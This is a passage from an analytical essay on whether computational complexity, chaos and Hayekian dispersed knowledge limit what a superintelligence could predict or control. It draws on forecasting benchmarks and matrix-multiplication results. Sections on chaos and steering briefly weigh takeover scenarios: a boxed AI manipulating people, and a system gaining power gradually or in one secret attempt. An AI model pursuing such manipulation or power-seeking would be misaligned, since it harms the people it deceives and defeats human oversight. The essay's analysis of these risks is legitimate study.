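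*The Structure of Opacity* (2025) applies this idea to superintelligence. The essay compares a law of physics to a program and the future to its output, so a machine that knew the exact laws might still have to "run the law" to learn what happens. Whether it must depends on the question. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas, which is usually what people care about, without following any of its molecules. They can't predict which molecule will hit a certain spot on the container at noon without following the molecules.

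Chess is a useful test case because people know its rules completely. Google DeepMind trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network evaluates only the current position, without searching through future moves. In 2024 it reached a rating of nearly 2900 in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, but it remained weaker than Stockfish with search. *The Structure of Opacity* treats this result as evidence that there is no compact substitute for search. The result is at least as good evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the network replaced most of what search provides with 270 million parameters, a tiny number compared with the roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions in chess.

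The essay concedes that its argument rests on theorems about the worst case, and that the process you care about may well have a short cut. For natural systems, irreducibility is usually a conjecture people make after looking for a short cut and not finding one.

### Searches that grow too fast

Many practical problems require a large number of yes-or-no choices. Suppose a government wants the best combination of n possible projects, and the value of each depends on which others it funds. There are 2ⁿ combinations. With 50 projects, that is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ combinations a second, which is about as many basic operations as the fastest supercomputers perform, would check them all in about a thousandth of a second. With 300 projects there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and the same computer would take about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe.

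Faster hardware hardly helps. In an hour this computer can handle 71 projects, and one a million times faster could handle 91. So if exhaustive search were the only option, a system with vastly more computing power could solve only slightly larger problems.

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if every method of solving it takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Choosing the best set of projects is NP-hard, and so is the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Computing a market equilibrium can also be very hard. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems are intractable, which would follow if P, the class of problems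 that can be solved quickly, is not equal to NP.

AI has proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The determinant of an n-by-n table of numbers is a sum of products, half of them with minus signs, and computers can calculate it in about n³ steps. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far more than the proofs show are necessary.

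### Why complexity is a weak barrier

The writer Ramez Naam argued from such growth rates that AI will not quickly get far ahead of people. He reasoned that most interesting problems become harder much faster than they become larger, and that making a more intelligent mind is probably one of them. He pointed to computational chemistry, which is still difficult although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s.

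Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step of this argument. The theorems typically concern methods that must find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst, and practical problems rarely require that. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet people have found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 points, where the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by closing that gap.

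Naam had also mentioned protein folding, which is NP-hard in simplified models. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins with about the accuracy of experiments, without simulating how they fold. Evolution has favored proteins that fold reliably, so the worst cases may be rare in living things. AlphaFold 2 found regularities in existing proteins and didn't need a method that works for every possible protein.

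Sometimes people can change a problem instead of solving it. If a warehouse robot is poor at recognizing its surroundings, its owners can put barcodes on the floor. Code breaking is a more worrying example. Breaking a good cipher directly may be infeasible, and an approximately correct key is worthless. But as Branwen describes, intelligence agencies have often avoided having to break the cipher by stealing keys, intercepting computers in the mail and exploiting faulty software.

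Branwen also argues that intractable problems are intractable for people too, so a machine needs only to do better than they do. Branwen quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb were better than ours. Small advantages can also accumulate. By Branwen's estimate, a 2016 chess program would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

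The essay is a convincing reply to the claim that complexity will keep AI weak, but it doesn't establish that a powerful AI could answer any question. For some NP-hard problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case. On problems where nobody can find any structure to exploit, a superintelligence would do only slightly better than an ordinary computer, as with the 71 projects and the 91. Cowen's claim that intelligence has diminishing returns in many areas is correct for problems like these, but we don't know how many important problems are of this kind.

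### Where matrix multiplication stops improving

Proving that no short cut exists is usually very hard. *The Structure of Opacity*, last revised in May 2026, called such proofs "among the hardest open problems in mathematics". Six months later, an AI model produced such a proof for matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. An earlier result had greatly improved the best known method.

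A matrix is a table of numbers. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. The trick also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can cut a large matrix into four blocks, replace the product with 7 smaller products, and repeat. Each halving of the size multiplies the number of products by 7, and n can be halved log₂n times, which gives

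7^(log₂n) = n^(log₂7) ≈ n^2.81

The minimum number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^ω, up to arbitrarily small margins in the exponent ω. This exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that researchers had lowered the upper bound to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2.

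In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Human researchers soon proved the result again in several ways and extended it to other number systems. Shpilka (2026) wrote out an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that 9/4 is also the minimum.

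The proof starts by supposing that some algorithm has a smaller exponent. It then uses the algorithm to shrink a type of computing network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this step produces networks that use ever fewer resources for their size. But another part of the proof establishes the minimum resources such networks need, and the shrinking would eventually go below that minimum, so the faster algorithm cannot exist. OpenAI formalized the result in Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the group rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch in early December and that two independent checkers accepted it.

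The new exponent has little practical use because it describes what happens as matrices grow without limit. Ignoring constant factors, a method with exponent 2 would need about 1/32 as many operations as one with exponent 9/4 for matrices with a million rows. We now know that no system, however intelligent, can find a method with exponent 2 that works by ordinary arithmetic operations on the entries.

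The lower bound surprised experts more than the faster method did. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), wrote that in October he had thought either someone would beat 2.25 or a long period without improvement would gradually persuade him that it was optimal. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove it optimal. He compared the situation to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which people long believed was impossible before they had any idea how to prove it.

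The history of the exponent also shows the risk of inferring limits from a lack of progress. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the upper bound only from about 2.376 to 2.371. The best human method was still well short of the limit, though the limit was higher than the value of 2 that many experts expected. A cautious observer could easily have concluded from the slow progress that researchers had almost reached it.

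## Chaos and the limits of prediction

In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so a computer can apply an exactly known law in a fraction of a second and still produce a useless forecast because its starting measurements were slightly wrong. This differs from computational irreducibility, which makes an answer slow to work out rather than wrong. Beyond a certain point, more computing power doesn't help, and better measurements help much less than one might expect.

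In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. He wrote that for such a mind "nothing would be uncertain". In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) asked how much this mind could still predict if its measurements were very good but not perfect.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

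Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a chaotic system with a small error δ₀. After a time t the error has grown to about

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Halving the initial error adds (ln 2)/λ to the horizon, the time an error takes to double. If errors double every day, instruments twice as accurate add one day to the forecast, and instruments a thousand times as accurate add only about ten. When errors grow steadily instead of exponentially, halving the initial error doubles the horizon.

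Even the planets' orbits are chaotic, but errors in their predicted positions grow slowly, by about tenfold every ten million years, as the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989. Astronomers can therefore compress a century of planetary positions into a few equations and starting values, but they can't predict where on its orbit the Earth will be in 100 million years.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works out the horizon for a much faster system. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI. In its simplified game, a ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, whose edges are at least L = 5 cm apart. If the ball's path would pass a distance b from the center of a disk, the ball hits the surface at an angle θ given by b = R sin θ. Shifting the path by a tiny amount db changes that angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball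 leaves at the same angle on the other side, so its new direction changes by 2dθ. By the time it has traveled the distance L to the next disk, it is off course by at least

2L dθ = (2L / (R cos θ)) db ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db

So every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ meter, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ meter, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

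A pinball player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimeter could predict about three bounces. Aiming a million times more accurately, to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine. AI Impacts claims that quantum mechanics forbids any greater accuracy, but for an 80-gram ball moving at a meter a second, the uncertainty principle allows an aim about ten million times finer than the width of an atom. This correction barely affects the argument, because by the same calculation it raises the limit only from 12 bounces to about 22.

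### What chaos rules out

Heninger and Johnson defined a superintelligence as a system with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as physical law allows, so no weaker system can do anything it cannot. They pointed out that even this system could do little better than people at a task that is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no intelligence could do it well. Chaos proves that some tasks are of the second kind.

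Chaos is one of the few places where a proof supports Cowen's doubt. Past the prediction horizon, a more intelligent forecaster does no better than a less intelligent one with equally good instruments. But the proof covers only particular questions, and people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its exact course. A meteorologist doesn't know whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but knows quite well how often it rains there in July, which is what someone planning a reservoir needs to know.

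A chaotic system's statistics can also be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe systems whose averages drift chaotically, and others that settle into different patterns depending on how they start. Some regularities survive even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. A superintelligence might find such regularities that people have missed, but it could not recover the detail that chaos has destroyed.

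Their claims about the human brain are more tentative. Experimenters have found chaos in single neurons and small networks, but the same neurons can also behave non-chaotically, and nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies atomic noise into differences in behavior. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story that this unpredictability would undermine, in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, setting off a long chain of events that the AI had planned.

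Chaos is a good reason to dismiss the idea that a superintelligent system could manipulate people by predicting their every reaction in advance, but most manipulation doesn't work like that. A con artist watches the victim's face and changes his approach when it isn't working. Someone who sends a million fraudulent emails doesn't have to predict any one person, because a small and fairly steady fraction will reply.

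The essay also suggests that chaos might be essential to some of what brains do, which could make copying a brain on an ordinary computer extremely difficult or even impossible. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that a random number generator could do anything useful that chaos does, since chaos has no other useful effects that anyone could predict. This seems right for most purposes, because a copy of a brain would have to think like the original but wouldn't need to have the same thought at the same moment. Developers have since built very capable AI without copying a brain, so this part of the argument now has little bearing on whether superintelligence is possible.

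### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The formula for the prediction horizon implies that sufficiently accurate measurements could extend a forecast to any length. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may not allow this, because it contains motions of every size and errors grow fastest in the smallest. An error in a small eddy soon spoils the forecast for that eddy, then for eddies twice as large, and eventually for whole storm systems.

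Suppose an error takes a time T to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half their size. In a common kind of turbulence, the time at each step is proportional to the size of the eddy raised to the power 2/3, so halving the size multiplies the time by about 0.63. If the error starts in arbitrarily small eddies, the total time is

T (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T

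The sum is finite, so measuring smaller and smaller eddies adds less and less time, and no instrument can push the horizon past 2.7T. Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, storm systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Meteorologists often credit Lorenz with the limit instead. He later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for real weather. In more recent simulations, the limit is around 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

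Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They started with a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020, ran GraphCast forward, and compared its forecast with the actual weather. They then calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, made a small adjustment, and repeated the process many times while gradually lengthening the forecast. For 732 starting times across the year, this reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. They tuned a smaller set of 61 forecasts over 32 days, and these were still practically useful after 27.5 days, with some skill detectable up to day 33.

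Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because tuning the starting states required knowing the weather that followed. The experiment shows only that suitable starting states exist. They differ from the standard reconstruction by about the typical error of such reconstructions, so a forecaster in 2020 could not have identified them.

It is also unclear whether the tuned states are closer to the truth or merely compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. So some of the improvement probably came from more accurate states, but much of it was specific to GraphCast.

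In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim tuned GraphCast itself and left the starting state alone (*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*). This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they tuned only the starting state. A close fit in hindsight therefore doesn't show whether the measurements or the model were wrong. They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Under this rule, the improvement from the new starting states alone fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that forecast skill at 30 days is evidence of a longer natural limit.

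Their doubt is justified. The starting state contains about 10.8 million adjustable numbers, and chaos gives each of them a large effect on the weather weeks later. Someone who knows the outcome can therefore adjust them until the model reaches it, even if the real atmosphere got there partly because of small disturbances that no starting state would have shown. GraphCast's grid points are also about 110 kilometers apart, so it leaves out the small eddies that Lorenz's argument depends on. The two-week limit may be too low, but these experiments haven't shown that it is.

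### Predicting lives and elections

Nobody has equations for a person's life, so the horizon formula doesn't apply directly, but researchers can still measure how well people and machines predict. The best-known test for individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. The 160 research teams received data on 4,242 families up to the child's ninth year, with 12,942 variables for each family. They also received some of the results from age 15 and had to predict the rest. The six outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether it was struggling to pay for basics.

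The organizers scored the predictions with R², the share of squared error that a prediction removes compared with guessing the average for everyone. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than with that guess. The best machine-learning models were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

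These results came before modern language models, and they don't prove that lives are chaotic. With three times as many variables as families, even an excellent method would struggle to tell real patterns from coincidences. The surveys also missed much that matters, such as a good teacher. Neither problem limits what an intelligent system could predict with better data. A parent's death when the child is twelve is different, because there may have been no sign of it in the data at age nine.

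Forecasters of public events have a much better record, and AI has recently caught up with them. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their reasoning, which was close to Cowen's, was that chance limits the accuracy of such forecasts and that the best human forecasters are already near that limit.

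The forecasting site Metaculus regularly tests something close to this prediction by pitting a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where the two p's are the probabilities that each team gave to what actually happened. A score of zero is a tie, and −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported these averages:

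| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gaps in both 2026 seasons are small enough to be due to chance. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring comparison used 99 questions on subjects from politics to Tesla's car deliveries, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. Individual professionals still took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six, including the top four, in the summer.

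Other comparisons also put AI systems and top human forecasters about level. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 while the AI systems had kept improving, and in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the test has only yes-or-no questions. Both objections are fair, but the Metaculus comparison has neither weakness and gives much the same result. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for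 the first time.

Cowen anticipated how quickly AI forecasting would improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, he expected AI to match top forecasters within one or two years, while the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15. The forecaster de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

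Narayanan and Kapoor have not been proved wrong yet, since a tie is not a meaningful win for the bots. But the bots closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers whether AI will level off at or just above the human level, because events themselves are not much more predictable than that, or improve far beyond it. Two seasons with a gap near zero are compatible with either outcome.

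Forecasting scores alone can't show how close anyone is to the limit of prediction. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, the ideal forecast is 30%, and its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In an earlier round of ForecastBench, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. Nobody knows how much of the 0.081 came from chance and how much from avoidable mistakes.

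At least some forecasting error probably comes from correctable mistakes. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of Alexander's examples, they gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. One surprise proves little, but an error in the same direction every year isn't just chance, and a better forecaster could correct it.

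To run things, a system would also need to forecast what would happen if it acted, which is harder. Unemployment is often higher a year after a central bank cuts interest rates, but this may be because central banks cut rates when they expect trouble. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

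### Steering instead of predicting

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. A comment in the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests one reason, which is that someone with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

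Good pinball players can't predict twelve bounces, so they play in a way that rarely requires them to predict more than one or two. AI Impacts describes how professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and avoid the chaotic parts of the board.

Frequent correction can even tame the chaotic part. Suppose a controller measures a system with error m and corrects it at regular intervals of length τ. Just before each correction the error has grown to m e^(λτ). It stays within the tolerated size Δ as long as

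τ < (1/λ) ln(Δ/m)

The right-hand side is again the prediction horizon. A controller only has to predict as far as its next correction to keep going indefinitely. If the player who can see three bounces ahead could also nudge the ball with a magnet after each bounce, with an accuracy of a tenth of a millimeter and fairly square hits, the ball would be only about half a millimeter off course by the next nudge. The player could then keep it bouncing between the disks.

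Chaos can also reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA's ISEE-3 spacecraft had little fuel left. Engineers used small, well-timed burns and several passes by the Moon to send it to a comet, which it reached in 1985.

Steering fails when an action's results take longer to appear than the prediction horizon. A change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect on prices, and economists are poor at predicting recessions that far ahead. Larger corrections can then make things worse, as when someone turns up the heat in a shower that responds slowly and is scalded a few seconds later. A more intelligent system would do better only if it found earlier signs of what the last change had done, or an action that worked faster.

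The controller also needs enough power to make the correction. Meteorologists can forecast a hurricane several days ahead, but nobody has a practical way to divert it. Some mistakes, such as releasing a dangerous virus or starting a nuclear war, cannot be corrected at all. A system trying to outsmart humanity could learn from each setback if it gained influence gradually, but if it had to seize power in a single secret attempt, it would depend much more on predictions that chaos might spoil.

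Even where correction is possible, someone has to notice the error in time. In an economy the earliest sign of trouble may be a half-empty shelf or a customer who doesn't come back, and a distant controller can respond only if that news reaches it.

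## Hayek on knowledge no single mind can hold

In his best-known argument, Friedrich Hayek explained how news of a half-empty shelf reaches people who can act on it. He developed the argument during the socialist calculation debate, a long dispute over whether a socialist state could plan an economy.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the dispute in 1920. If the state owned every factory and machine, he argued, nobody would trade them, so they would have no prices, and planners could not work out the cheapest way to make anything. Suppose engineers can build a bridge with 1,000 tons of steel, or a lighter one with 600 tons and 9,000 extra hours of labor. They need to know the prices of steel and labor to tell which is cheaper. If steel costs $1,000 a ton and labor $30 an hour, the lighter bridge saves $400,000 of steel for $270,000 of labor. At $50 an hour, the extra labor would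 cost $450,000, and the heavier bridge would be cheaper.

Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for every good, raise it if the good ran short, and lower it if the good piled up. Abba Lerner worked out a similar scheme. Lange credited Mises with making socialists face the problem. In the 1960s he added that a computer could solve the equations for these prices in less than a second.

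Cowen told Patel that the Soviet Union's early attempt at true central planning failed so quickly that even Lenin abandoned it. He regards the later Soviet economy as a very bad decentralized system, in which managers looked after themselves and set prices too low so that they could take bribes. If he is right, that economy's poor performance is weaker evidence against central planning than people usually assume.

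### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that economists had misunderstood the problem of organizing an economy. Nobody ever has all the relevant information in one place. If planners did know everyone's wants and all the available resources and techniques, they could find the best plan by logic alone. In the best plan, any two goods can replace each other at the same rate in every use. Suppose one factory could give up a ton of steel for two tons of copper and be no worse off, while another would willingly give three tons of copper for a ton of steel. Both would gain by swapping at two and a half, so the plan could be improved.

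Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, by which he meant knowledge of general rules. But he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and someone who knows about a surplus stock that could be used when supplies are interrupted. Hayek considered such knowledge as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique. But it goes out of date quickly, and the people who have it can use it only if they make the decision themselves or cooperate with whoever does.

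Sending statistics to a central office would not solve the problem, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters. A report of 500 tons of steel doesn't help a builder if the steel is the wrong thickness and in another city. Conditions also keep changing, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because of change. Goods keep arriving because another supplier steps in at once when the usual one fails to deliver. He concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions, but that this person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy.

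Prices provide that information. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer. To put numbers on it, suppose tin costs $30 a kilogram. A can maker would switch to another material if the price passed $33, while a solder maker would pay up to $80. When a mine floods and the price rises to $36, the can maker stops buying tin and the solder maker continues, so the remaining tin goes where it is worth more. Neither firm has to know about the flood, and no official has to know either firm's limit. The can maker now buys more aluminum, which raises its price, and other aluminum users adjust in turn. Everyone would have responded the same way if a new use for tin had raised the price instead.

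A price therefore makes an economy legible for one narrow purpose. A tin buyer sees one number instead of a description of every mine and factory that affects the supply. Hayek thought that even a planner who knew everything would need such numbers, because without them the planner would have to solve the whole allocation problem again after every small change.

Cowen thinks Hayek sometimes wrote as if people needed only the price. In practice they also watch quantities, the terms of sale and how fast others react. A price also leaves out how much buyers would lose if they could get nothing. Nobody can tell from the $36 price that the solder maker would pay $80, which is the figure that matters if tin stops arriving. Cowen's example was a country that could not buy vaccines from India during the pandemic because it was at the back of the queue.

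People often merge this argument with three other ideas: that some knowledge is tacit, that some doesn't exist until people compete, and that no mind can fully explain itself. A faster computer would affect each differently.

### Scattered facts

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek said that the hard part of prediction is finding out the particular facts, which he thought was sometimes impossible. With modern computers, he said, it should be easy to put the data into a theory and derive a prediction. He noted that Vilfredo Pareto, a founder of the mathematical theory of markets, had called it "absurd" to assume that anyone could collect all the data. Spanish scholars of the sixteenth century had already written that the exact mathematical price of a good depends on so many circumstances that only God could know it.

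A physicist can often avoid this difficulty by using averages, as with the pressure of a gas. Hayek argued that averages are not enough for a market, because the outcome depends on how the individual parts are connected. If a factory has only one supplier of a vital component, the average reliability of suppliers is a poor guide to the factory's prospects. Economists can therefore predict the general pattern, such as a shortage raising the price, but not the price itself. In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, Scheall calls this a data problem and argues that Hayek's account also implies a separate problem with the theories themselves.

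Better sensors and communications can supply facts that more computing power can't, and Hayek never proved that gathering the facts is impossible in principle. In 1945 he wrote that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the market's solution. The strength of this obstacle therefore depends on technology and on whether people tell the truth. A manager who expects a higher quota for admitting to spare capacity has a good reason to hide it, however powerful the planner's computer is.

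### Skills that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, developed the idea of tacit knowledge. His main example, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), was riding a bicycle. Cyclists know how to keep their balance, but most can't explain how, and some have an entirely wrong idea of it. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they can't diagnose it reliably until they have practiced on patients. Polanyi also described how Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated to identify his suspected accomplice from photographs and recognized him only after seeing a film of him walking about.

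In an experiment that Polanyi cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked to identify them, they named the wrong ones. Anyone with a record of the experiment could have listed the right ones. So a person's inability to state something doesn't prevent an observer from working it out.

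Polanyi acknowledged that researchers can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, but he thought such studies would always be incomplete because a learner also has to find the knack of combining the movements. Apprentices find it by watching, trying and being corrected. More computing power could help a machine do the same if it had enough recordings or practice. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle to a planner who relies on questionnaires, but not necessarily to a system that learns from examples.

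### Facts that competition brings out

In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek pointed out that holding a sporting contest would be absurd if we knew in advance who would win. He thought the same was true of markets. Economists usually start with a given list of scarce goods, but competition has to reveal which things are worth making and how scarce they are. As Conversable Economist's *Hayek on Decentralized Information in Markets* (2025) puts it, producers of tin "literally don't know" how they would adjust to a shortage elsewhere until they try.

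Some of these facts already exist, but nobody has looked for them. A geologist with a good computer model might work out in advance whether an old tin mine could reopen cheaply, and more computing power would help. Other facts depend on choices people haven't made yet. Customers may not know whether they will like a new kind of tea until they taste it, and their opinion may then depend on what their friends drink. A powerful system could predict some of these choices. To learn the rest, it would have to sell some tea and see how customers responded, and more computing power would not shorten the wait.

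A single organization can also run trials, as when a supermarket chain tests a tea in ten shops before stocking it in the other thousand. Hayek answered that in an organization only the managers' knowledge affects the decisions, whereas in a market people can try something that every manager in the industry considers foolish. This is a good reason to have many independent attempts, but it doesn't show that one system couldn't make them.

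Hayek admitted that nobody can directly measure how well competition works as a method of discovery, because an observer would have to know all the useful facts already to find out what share of them it uncovers. He relied instead on comparing societies, and believed that those that used competition had clearly done better. He accepted that these societies still produce less than they could "if in fact all the knowledge that anyone possessed or could acquire" were in one computer, but he knew of no way to put it there.

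### Can a mind explain itself?

Hayek made his most general claim about the limits of knowledge in *The Sensory Order* (1952), his book on psychology. He thought that explaining something means building a model of it, which requires sorting things into classes. He argued that anything that sorts objects must be more complex than the objects it sorts. If so, no brain can fully explain itself or another brain of equal complexity.

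An object that may or may not have each of ten properties can be any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds. In his argument, Hayek measured the object's complexity by its number of properties and the sorting machine's by the number of kinds it can distinguish, which made the machine far more complex by his count. But much of this gap comes from using two different measures. A machine can distinguish all 1,024 kinds with only ten lamps, one for each property.

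Hayek's example of a calculator has a similar weakness. A calculator that can show numbers up to 999,999,999 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ different additions, counting only sums of two whole numbers. That count is too large for it to display as a single number, but the count has 18 digits, so the calculator could show it in two halves.

Turing's proof about the halting problem is a better argument for part of Hayek's conclusion, because it rules out a program that correctly predicts every program, itself included. This limits self-prediction but doesn't stop a larger system from explaining a smaller one. Hayek accepted this, writing that a more complex brain might explain ours and that people might even build a machine that could predict how a brain will act. Of the four ideas, more computing power helps most directly with this one.

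A single system that managed an economy would still have to predict the effects of its own announcements. If it forecast a shortage of bread, people might buy extra loaves and cause one. It could sometimes solve this problem by looking for a forecast that stays true after people react to it. It wouldn't need a complete explanation of itself to do so.

### Does anyone have to solve the equations?

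Patel raised a different objection to planning. Even with all the data in one place, computer scientists have found that calculating a general equilibrium is intractable in the worst case. A general equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good at once. If there are n goods, and zᵢ is the demand for good i minus its supply, the prices must satisfy

zᵢ(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = 0 for every i

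Each equation contains all the prices, because the price of aluminum affects the demand for tin. Patel wondered how the market solves such a problem.

Lange's planning board would have tried to solve it by repeatedly applying a simple rule:

new pᵢ = old pᵢ + k zᵢ

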